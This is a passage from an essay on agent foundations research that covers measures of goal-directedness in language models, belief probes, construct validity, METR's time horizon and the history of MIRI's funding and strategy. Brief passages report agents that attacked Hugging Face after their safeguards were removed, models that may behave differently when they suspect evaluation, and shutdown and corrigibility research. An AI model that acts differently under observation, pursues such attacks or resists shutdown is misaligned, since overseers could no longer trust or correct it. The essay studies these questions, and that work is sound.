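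A program can find the best β step by step. It might start with β at 0, where the modelled mouse moves at random and has an average utility of 0. The 90 per cent mouse averages 0.8, so the program raises β by the difference, 0.8. The modelled mouse now averages 0.66, so the program raises β by another 0.14. It continues until the averages match, at a β of about 1.10. If the mouse makes a series of decisions, the program works backwards from the last one to calculate *Q*. If nobody knows the utility function, the program adjusts that too, but it may then miss the best answer and report too low a score.

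MacDermott and colleagues proved that doubling the utilities leaves the score unchanged, and that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. They also proved that a system must be at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow as towards its state next week, if it can affect next week only through tomorrow. So an inspector may not have to watch a system for years to find evidence of a long-term goal.

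The emptiness problem returns if a goal can refer to the system's own actions, because any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

The experimenters tested the measure of goal-directedness on a simulated agent in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without going over a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it one square closer to the edge. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they made the task easier by adding more goal squares, the score for the official goal also fell, because many policies now did well and success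 was weaker evidence of a goal. But the score stayed high when the program could choose the utility function itself. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the official goal did.

The experiments were small, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that computing the score for a large system may be impractical. Measuring the wrong variables will also give a strongly goal-directed system a low score. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different situations. MEG therefore measures the evidence for a goal in one set of circumstances, so a high score is informative but a low score doesn't show that a system is harmless.

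### Separating willingness from ability

MEG can't tell whether a mouse that misses the cheese has a poor sense of smell or isn't hungry. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their score is

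GD = (R<sub>actual</sub> − R<sub>random</sub>) / (R<sub>able</sub> − R<sub>random</sub>)

where R<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average result, R<sub>random</sub> is the average result of acting at random, and R<sub>able</sub> is what the model would achieve by making full use of its abilities.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. With four blocks to choose from, two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 centimetres but actually averages 16.35. Its score is its actual improvement over random choice divided by the improvement it is capable of, or 1.35 / 1.8 = 0.75. The 0.2 centimetres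 between 16.8 and 17 don't count against the model, because they are beyond its ability.

Everitt and colleagues tested a model on each part of the task separately to find out what it could do. They asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices by a builder who made errors of the same size but always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

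Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Five blocks can be divided into two towers in 15 ways, so the task tests whether a model will work through the possibilities. In a third task, the model also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these with measuring.

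Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and noted that it should probably take more measurements, but started building anyway.

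The score also differed from success at the task. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, so it scored lower. Long conversations can make models perform worse, so Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the separate parts of the task in a single conversation. The models generally still did better than on the full task, which suggests that length wasn't the main problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

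All of this assumes that a model uses more of its ability on a short task than on a long one. It also depends on an assumption about the model's other goals. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly, so a model that measures each block once might be pursuing speed very consistently. Everitt and colleagues measured only how strongly the models pursued the goal in the prompt.

These results are also a poor guide to newer models. Everitt and colleagues tried some of the reasoning models of the time, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, but these models often made up the program's replies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't give up after one attempt, and their problem was trying too hard. They weren't typical of the models people use, though, because OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards.

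The score wasn't designed to detect that problem. A model that makes full use of its abilities gets 1, whether or not it breaks rules. If it cheated and did better than its tested abilities allowed, it would score above 1, and Everitt and colleagues would conclude that they had misjudged its abilities. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) notes that frontier models can reason about whether they are being evaluated and may behave differently if they think they are. A model's willingness in a test may therefore differ from its willingness in actual use.

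In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a complete text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In 7-by-7 grids, 97 per cent of its moves were among the best available, compared with 79 per cent in 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on accidental features of the layout.

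Keys did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour resembles that of the network that learned to head for the green square.

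### Finding out what a model believes

A model that takes a wrong turn in a maze may be pursuing the goal with a mistaken belief about the maze's layout. To check, researchers train a "probe", a small separate program that predicts a fact from the network's internal activity. The probe may predict the fact correctly even if that activity doesn't amount to a belief, so researchers need standards for deciding when it does.

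In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for when a model's internal representation counts as a belief. Accuracy requires that, on subjects the model should know about, what it represents as true is mostly true. Coherence requires its probabilities to be consistent, so if it gives a claim a probability of 0.9, it should give the denial 0.1. Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across different subjects. The last standard, use, requires the representation to affect what the model does.

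Accuracy isn't enough, because a probe trained on statements about cities might detect only whether a statement sounds familiar, and then fail on chemistry. Coherence isn't enough either, because a network might track how many people accept a claim. If 80 per cent accept it and 20 per cent reject it, those figures are coherent, but they aren't the model's own beliefs. Uniformity would help with the first problem, because a researcher who found the representation in one subject could read it in another. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to be uniform only to some degree. They also accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. Someone who follows Dennett, for instance, could attribute beliefs to a model without looking inside it.

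A study by Arghal and colleagues shows how hard it is to meet all these standards, though they didn't set out to apply them. They trained a probe to predict what was in each square of the maze from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probe was correct about 70 per cent of the time. It was poor at finding walls, but on average placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions.

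They then worked out which moves would have been best if the decoded map had been correct. About 82 per cent of the model's moves were best by this standard. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, about 58 per cent would have been best on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues concluded that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

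This is reasonable, but the 58 per cent needs to be compared with the figure for a map with random errors. The model has only four possible moves, so even that map would make some wrong moves look right. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves slightly worse overall than the real maze did. Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because they had to pick a single square for the goal when the probe had marked several.

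By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the decoded map is moderately accurate. The probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, although there is only one, so the map either is incoherent or reflects real uncertainty. Arghal and colleagues tested it only on mazes, so their results provide little evidence of uniformity.

The evidence is weakest on whether the model used the map. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in one layer at a time, at the positions where the probe had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain other points in the text. So the probe may have read information that the model didn't use in that form. Earlier researchers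 studied a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board that did influence the network's output.

### Whether a score measures the right thing

Psychologists faced similar problems long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), following a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, defines this as the degree to which a measure supports appropriate inferences about an underlying attribute. A measure can fail by covering too little of the attribute, as a test of goal-directedness might if it involved only toy blocks. It can also pick up something irrelevant. Everitt and colleagues used the number of times a model measured a block as one sign of goal-directedness,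 but weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and repeated the same action, so a high count could reflect either persistence or a fault.

Construct validity is different from reliability, which means getting the same result under the same conditions. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is reliable but inaccurate. Confusing validity with reliability can be harder to spot in tests of AI agents. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that evaluators have treated several kinds of score as rough measures of a single "success", although an agent can complete a task while breaking the rules it was given.

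*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out several forms of evidence for validity. A good measure should agree with other measures of the same attribute and not with measures of different attributes. It should also relate to something outside the test that people care about.

Everitt and colleagues have some evidence of the first kind. Their tasks ranked the models in roughly the same order, and so did a test of whether a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. The scores also differed from plain task performance. But the team didn't show that a model with a high score behaves differently in real work, and they would ideally want hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before treating goal-directedness as an established property of models. MEG has stronger mathematical support, but it doesn't separate goals from ability, so its results are harder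 to interpret when a system does badly.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric that shows what such a measure would need before people used it as evidence of danger. For the top rating, researchers have to define the attribute precisely, distinguish it from similar ones, and address other explanations such as memorisation or obedience to instructions. Obedience is a particular problem for goal-directedness, because a model that follows its prompt and a model with its own goal may behave identically until their instructions change.

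*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes an approach from social science in which researchers start with a loose background concept, make it systematic, then design an instrument and take measurements. Agent foundations is mostly an attempt to carry out the second step, which gives theorists a clear role in experiments. If researchers skip that step, they can't tell whether a surprising result reflects a fact about agents or a fault in the test. Measurements can also help researchers spot a bad definition, for example if a score turns out to depend heavily on the agent's first move. So Altair is right that experiments can't supply the concepts, but the concepts still need checking, as his critics say.

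Some researchers use rougher scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intention. A system at level 0 only reacts and has no representation of a goal, while one at level 4 maintains self-directed agency across different contexts. An official could apply such a scale to a commercial product much more easily than they could apply MEG. But someone would still have to decide what counts as representing a goal, which is the question the formal definitions are meant to answer.

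### Time horizon as a proxy

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents doesn't require an answer to that question. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a model has a two-hour time horizon if it completes most ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and few eight-hour tasks. According to Levine, the longest horizon on a set of software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026, doubling roughly every seven months, and faster recently. METR considers measurements above sixteen hours unreliable with its current tasks.

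Levine notes that the time horizon tracks agency without specifying what a goal or a belief is. This is partly a strength, because METR can compare very different models over many years without settling disputes about definitions. The time horizon is much more useful than MEG for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do.

However, the time horizon combines qualities that the other measures try to separate. Two models could both have a two-hour horizon, one because it is highly skilled but tends to stop early, and the other because it is less skilled but keeps trying. Better instructions might greatly improve the first and do little for the second. The time horizon also measures only how well a model pursues goals that people set for it. OpenAI could have inferred from a long horizon that its agents were able to sustain a complicated attack, but not that they would start one. Measures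 of goal-directedness might eventually help predict whether agents would do so, but MacDermott, Everitt, Arghal and their colleagues have so far tested theirs only on small grids and toy blocks.

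## What counts as success when no criteria are agreed

Everitt and colleagues could measure how tall a tower a model had built, but theorists who define agency have no comparable measure of their own success. Dovetail states that its research problems lack well-defined success criteria because the field has no paradigm. It aims for definitions that people generally agree capture the relevant properties of AI systems, and for methods that solve the relevant problems.

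General agreement may take decades, so it doesn't help someone who has to decide now whether to fund the work, join it or give it up. People who disagree about definitions may also disagree about which problems are relevant. Philosophers, funders and researchers have suggested standards that people can apply sooner, though each of these standards can mislead.

### Carnap's conditions

Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he set out four conditions for doing it well. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. The rules for using it should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning people can use it to state many general laws or prove many theorems. It should also be as simple as the other conditions allow.

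One of his examples was "fish". People once counted whales as fish because whales live in the sea. Zoologists gave up some similarity to that older concept to gain fruitfulness. They adopted a narrower one that excludes whales, because they could say far more about cold-blooded animals with gills than about everything that swims.

Agent foundations researchers often depart from the ordinary meaning of a word to get a definition they can use in proofs. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers. Few people would talk that way, but the definition lets them prove that their procedure draws the right diagram. Such a definition can fail to answer the question that prompted it. In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson compared some formal definitions to a physiology textbook offered to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human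 heart. A theory that covers only a shutdown button could similarly fail to help someone who wonders whether an AI system will manipulate its operators.

Exactness and simplicity can mislead too. "Maximises some utility function" is exact, but it is true of every system. Conant and Ashby's definition of a model is simple, but even a caretaker who always keeps the shutters closed satisfies it. Fruitfulness is probably the most useful of Carnap's conditions here, as long as the theorems a definition leads to answer questions that people had before they saw it.

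### Deconfusion

MIRI preferred a different standard, deconfusion. Its *November 2018 newsletter* directed readers to an essay by Soares about the institute's new research and this focus. Soares defined the term as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", a definition that LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page quotes.

Logical induction does well by this test because it makes sense of doubt about an unknown digit of π. The test's weakness is that people have to judge their own confusion, and as Altair admitted, they can feel clear about beliefs that make no sense. It would be fairer to give several people who had learned a definition the same unfamiliar cases and see whether they reached the same answers, though they might still all be wrong in the same way.

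A field's total confusion is also hard to measure. As *confusion isn't going away* argues, people become less confused about any particular question, but their interests grow with their understanding, so there is probably no general trend towards less confusion. For example, nobody could be confused about how an agent should trust its own proofs until somebody had imagined an agent that proves things about itself. A field could therefore make steady progress and still have more puzzles every year. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring progress against a fixed list of questions, such as those in the 2014 agenda.

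### Impossibility results, use and prediction

Proofs that something can't be done depend less on anyone's feelings, and they can save years of work. Once theorists knew that no computable reasoner could both meet Gaifman's condition and become fully consistent in the limit, they could stop looking for one. But these proofs also rely on assumptions. Nayebi's result about the shutdown problem, for example, assumes an environment in which the agent can tamper with its reward. A theorist can also reach an impossibility result easily by adding one condition too many, in which case the problem is the choice of conditions.

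Dovetail is betting that people will be able to apply its results to the AI systems they build, so an obvious test is whether engineers and evaluators use them. A lack of use proves little in the short run. Number theory, for example, had few practical applications for centuries before cryptographers built codes on it in the 1970s. Widespread use doesn't prove a concept is sound either, since METR's time horizon is popular even though it leaves "goal" and "belief" undefined.

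Predicting progress makes it harder to adjust the standard for success afterwards. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant forecast how much progress researchers would make in each area between February and December, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Such forecasts could show whether researchers know how well their work is going, but outsiders learn little if the forecasters also decide what counts as "sizable". MIRI also reorganised its categories that year, which complicates comparisons.

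Forecasts of this kind are also about researchers. A theory of agents would have much stronger support if it correctly predicted something surprising about an AI system.

### What outside experts thought

A donor who can't judge the work can ask experts. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy did this in 2016 when deciding how much to give MIRI.

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to learn what an additional researcher might contribute. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

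Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One of its staff, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

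The fifth result was logical induction. MIRI hadn't written it up yet and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing a presentation.

Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that reasons about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. Reviews of an unfinished draft by Kosoy were very mixed. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

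Open Philanthropy's advisers generally didn't believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. But Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's potential tentative. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

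Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Even the smaller sum was partly for things other than research, such as MIRI's early efforts to explain the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the review.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed unless they had time for much longer discussions, and that this would be true whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their verdict was weak evidence. Suppose good theoretical work impresses an expert 10 per cent of the time and poor work impresses one 5 per cent of the time. A donor begins by thinking that the work is equally likely to be good or poor, and then learns that an expert was unimpressed. The probability that the work is good falls only slightly:

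0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

With the same numbers, one impressed expert would raise it to about 0.67. So MIRI's prediction is a reason to give less weight to a bad review and more to a good one. But the fact that the prediction came true doesn't count in MIRI's favour, because an organisation with no worthwhile results could have made the same prediction.

The next year, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI sooner than it had expected and increased it to $1.25 million a year for three years. One reason, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017), was that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement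 of MIRI's approach. MIRI told its supporters in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that the logical induction paper had improved the funder's opinion of its technical work.

How much weight a funder should give one enthusiastic expert depends on how many others it consulted. In the example above, if exactly one of 20 independent experts were impressed, the probability that the work was good would fall to about 0.42. Before the new review, Open Philanthropy had found nobody as well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research, but it concluded that there was now a much more robust case for giving the work a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

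MIRI's later funding is an even poorer measure of its research results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2.65 million over two years, though its view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little.

### Five results compared

The table applies these standards to five results. "Not shown" means that there is no clear evidence either way, which is different from failure.

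| Standard | Logical induction | Corrigibility | Causal definition of agents | World-model theorems | Natural latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Meets 12 of the 17 conditions researchers had collected | Covers a shutdown button, a small part of the idea | Excludes rocks, but counts thermostats only with their designers | Even a huge lookup table can contain a "model" | Fits an order number; not shown for "diamond" |
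| Exactness | Exact | Exact for the button, but "manipulation" is still vague | Exact once someone has chosen the variables | Exact | Exact, but near misses depend on the measure of error |
| Fruitfulness | Ten of the conditions follow from the criterion | Several later proposals, with different lists of conditions | A proof that the procedure draws the right diagram | A way to extract a model from an agent's choices | A guarantee that concepts will translate |
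| Simplicity | One criterion, but an impractical algorithm | Five conditions and nothing that unifies them | One sentence | Short conclusions, long lists of assumptions | Two conditions |
| Deconfusion | Makes sense of doubt about digits of π | Explains why obvious remedies fail | Separates goals from means in simple cases | Replace an older theorem that people often misread | Explain when two agents' concepts match |
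| Outside judgement | One very favourable review, but advisers remained sceptical | Other researchers keep revising the list | Abel and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the observer | Nayebi extended them to less perfect agents | Two readers found an error in a related proof |
| Impossibility results | No computable reasoner can also meet Gaifman's condition | No single reward works in every environment Nayebi considers | Not shown | Goals one step ahead don't require a model | Nothing else guarantees translation |
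| Use by people who build or evaluate AI | Not shown | Not shown for the formal version | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Predictions stated in advance | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Errors in a small simulation shrank about as fast as the theory implies | Not shown |

Some standards matter much more for safety than others, so adding up the cells would be a mistake. The results do best on standards that theorists can check with pencil and paper. The last two rows, whose standards require an AI system, are almost empty.

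We would expect a record like this from a young mathematical subject, but also from one with no connection to real AI. The age of the results helps a little in telling which this is. Corrigibility dates from 2015 and logical induction from 2016, and about ten years later neither formal theory has a clear record of use. The world-model theorems are much newer and already come with a method tried on simulated agents.

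### Progress and degeneration

Imre Lakatos thought people should judge a series of theories over time rather than a single theory at one moment. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away problems after they appear.

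Nineteenth-century astronomers noticed that Uranus didn't follow the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but nobody could confirm that it existed. An astronomer who kept inventing reasons why Vulcan was invisible would have been defending Newton's theory in a degenerating way.

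Mathematicians can't look for a planet, but Lakatos found a similar difference in their work. *Proofs and Refutations*, his study of how mathematicians respond to counterexamples, is about Euler's rule for solid shapes with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, the rule is

V − E + F = 2

Euler's rule is that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. An ordinary cube fits the rule, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Someone can save the rule by declaring that the hollow cube isn't a proper solid, which Lakatos called "monster-barring". A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and use it to work out which shapes the rule covers.

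The repair to Wentworth and Lorell's mistaken proof replaced the faulty step, which is better than just excluding the counterexamples. The world-model theorems also look progressive, since later versions dropped some earlier assumptions and proved new results. By contrast, a theorist who excluded thermostats from a definition of agency only because people dislike calling them agents would be doing what Lakatos called "monster-barring", which means redefining a term to exclude an awkward case.

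Work on the shutdown problem is harder to classify. Several researchers have dropped one of the original conditions, which looks like a retreat unless it leads to something new. It did in Thornley's case, because he proposed a method of training agents that was not among the original options. So Lakatos's test can give different results for different parts of agent foundations.

Lakatos's standard also doesn't tell researchers when to abandon a programme. He accepted that a degenerating programme might recover, and he thought people could reasonably stay with one if they were honest about its record. Feyerabend objected that such a standard has no practical force without a time limit, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. AI safety researchers have something like a time limit, and MIRI's leaders relied on it.

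### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI's best-known admission of failure was about the mostly unpublished research it had begun in 2017, not agent foundations. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this project had "largely failed". It aimed to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. In December 2019 MIRI still thought the research was making steady progress, though the concrete results had been disappointing. A year later Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

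Soares wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can't easily tell, because MIRI kept most of the research private. In the same update, MIRI described Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", both agent foundations research, as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as depending on how people divide up a situation.

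Soares stopped partly because he thought that alignment researchers were working to a deadline and should abandon a project that was moving too slowly. A programme with a 1 per cent chance of solving its problem each year has about a 39 per cent chance of success over 50 years, but only about a 9 per cent chance over nine years, even if the research is equally good in both cases.

In late 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers about when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and their median answer was nine years (Malo Bourgon, 2024, *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*). This falls within the 20-year period in which Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought agent foundations especially unlikely to help.

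Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, also wrote that the field hadn't made much progress relative to what was required, "including at MIRI", and that most researchers were either working on side issues or assuming away the main difficulties. This verdict is much broader than Soares's in 2020. But the standard is extremely high, because MIRI thinks the field needs to understand how to align systems smarter than people. Research could fall far short of that and still contain important results.

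When MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team later that year, it praised the team's "stellar work" and gave the rapid progress of AI as the reason. It didn't claim to have found an error in the theory. The decision is therefore good evidence that the team's sponsors thought the work was too slow, but weak evidence that agency has no useful theory.

### The case for carrying on

Some people at MIRI disagreed with the change of strategy. In a note to Bourgon's post, one staff member argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. This person wanted to use MIRI's experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards, and thought technical arguments could influence regulators and AI companies in ways that public appeals might not.

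Readers of MIRI's newsletter raised a related objection. MIRI was now campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI, and one reader pointed out that a halt is useful only if people use the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it. The employee still thought the world was better off with such work.

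Another reader had drafted an open letter against closing the team, arguing that this research might be critical and should be ready in case AI systems became able to help with it. After talking to the team, the reader decided not to publish the letter, because the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and choose their own problems. But Demski lost much of his research time in the first half of 2024 to discussing the team's future, applying for grants and looking for a job. He then asked for donations through Patreon, a website for regular supporters, and went back to his research.

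In the comments on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), a reader asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how it could tell. An employee, giving a personal opinion, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time, because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought a later research push had also been the right bet, although essentially nothing came of it.

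Influence on a discussion shows that people found the ideas useful to talk about, but not that the ideas are correct or make AI safer. It is also hard to learn from a record in which both successes and failures were good bets, unless someone wrote down the odds beforehand.

A reader of Altair's post on LessWrong defended abstract theory by arguing that critics who point out how many such theories come to nothing overlook the value of the successes. If one theory in a hundred matters, and that one is worth a thousand ordinary results, then each theory is worth ten ordinary results on average.

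The arithmetic is right, but the argument can justify continuing with almost anything, because supporters can always imagine a larger benefit. It is more persuasive when there is also evidence about the chance of success. Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2017 was similar, but it increased its grant only after receiving a favourable review, and it aimed to cover only about half of MIRI's budget.

### What would count as failure

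A definition fails if it gives the wrong answer when applied to a system. For example, an inspector might use a definition of search to conclude that a network does not search. If the network then solved mazes far too varied for it to have stored the routes, the definition would have failed to identify search. One clear case like this would be enough to reject the definition, but not agent foundations as a whole.

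A line of research would be failing if theorists spent years changing their conditions to avoid counterexamples and never proved anything that people outside their group wanted to know. Research on the shutdown problem would be failing in this way if every new proposal came with its own list of conditions and none led to an agent that developers could train and test.

The assumption that agency has a compact theory is harder to refute, because there might always be a better definition that nobody has found. Detailed study of trained networks could still provide strong evidence against it. If engineers found that networks with very similar behaviour pursued their goals through hundreds of unrelated mechanisms, a general theory of how agents work inside would seem unlikely, although a theory of their behaviour might still be possible. If developers used none of this research and still built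 very capable systems that reliably accepted correction, the theory might be true but unnecessary for safety.

These tests would be more useful if they had dates. In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI after two years and to want a stronger case, and one easier to evaluate, that its research was relevant. But it was also willing to accept impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or benefits of some other kind. MIRI could therefore have kept its funding without any progress in agent foundations.

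Altair's estimate is a better basis for a deadline. In 2025 he thought he might need a few more years to develop a theory with strong claims, and five years would be a generous reading of "a few". If by the end of 2030 nobody in the field has made a claim about trained networks that engineers can check and didn't already expect, that would be good evidence that the work is moving too slowly to help.

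## How a definition could become generally accepted

An exact definition of agency would do little for AI safety if only its inventors used it. Scientists have agreed on exact meanings for some words that were once vague, such as "computable" and "temperature". They still use several definitions of chaos and have never agreed on one for life. These histories suggest what it would take for researchers in agent foundations to agree on a definition, and whether they should hurry.

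### Computability

Altair hopes that researchers will recognise the right framework for agents when they read it, as mathematicians recognised Turing's definition of an effective method. But Alonzo Church had already proposed a good definition before Turing. In 1933 and 1934 he suggested that the functions people can calculate by following fixed steps are exactly those that can be expressed in his lambda calculus, a notation that builds functions by substituting one expression into another. According to the University of Helsinki's *COMPUTAIBILTY COURSE LECTURE 1*, it took a lot of work to show that this notation covered every function that seemed computable. Kurt Gödel still called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", as Church reported in a letter in November 1935.

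Gödel suggested another class, the general recursive functions, whose values a person can derive step by step from a set of equations. Stephen Kleene then proved that the two classes were identical. This was good evidence that neither definition was arbitrary, but both could have left out the same kind of calculation.

Turing made that hard to believe by analysing what people do when they calculate. Suppose a clerk adds 58 and 67 on squared paper. The clerk looks at the 8 and the 7, writes 5, remembers to carry 1 and moves one column to the left. The clerk does the same there, writing 2 and carrying 1, and finally writes the 1. Turing argued that every calculation breaks down into steps like these, because a person can tell apart only so many symbols and be in only so many states of mind. His imaginary machine can carry out all such steps, and he showed that it computes the same functions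 as Church's calculus.

This persuaded Gödel. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg notes that Gödel insisted in a manuscript from the 1930s that Herbrand, Church and Turing had provided a satisfactory definition of a mechanical procedure. The equivalence proofs showed that the definitions agreed, and Turing's analysis explained why they were right.

Mathematicians also needed the definition to answer an open question. David Hilbert had asked for a general procedure to determine whether any given formula of logic is provable, a problem known as the *Entscheidungsproblem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* quotes Turing's version, which is whether a machine could do this. If such a procedure had existed, someone could have shown this by presenting it, but to prove that there was none, Church and Turing needed a definition that covered every possible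 procedure.

Altair wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A LessWrong reader, citing Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing, replied that Turing designed the theory to solve Hilbert's problem and that it later turned out to be convenient for other purposes. Altair answered that he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction matters because agent foundations has no equivalent of Hilbert's problem. People outside the field are not already trying to answer a famous question that only a definition of an agent could settle.

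Even in this case, agreement wasn't complete. *Gödel and Turing's thesis* (Cassou-Noguès, 2008) describes how Gödel later criticised Turing for identifying every finite procedure with a mechanical one. Gödel thought there might be finite procedures that no machine could follow. Computer scientists didn't need to resolve this, because they were interested in machines.

### Temperature

Scientists who wanted to measure temperature had no true values to check their instruments against. Suppose a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water. In the same lukewarm bath, one might read 50 and the other 44. Comparing each liquid's expansion with the temperature would show which one expands evenly, but that requires a thermometer that people already trust.

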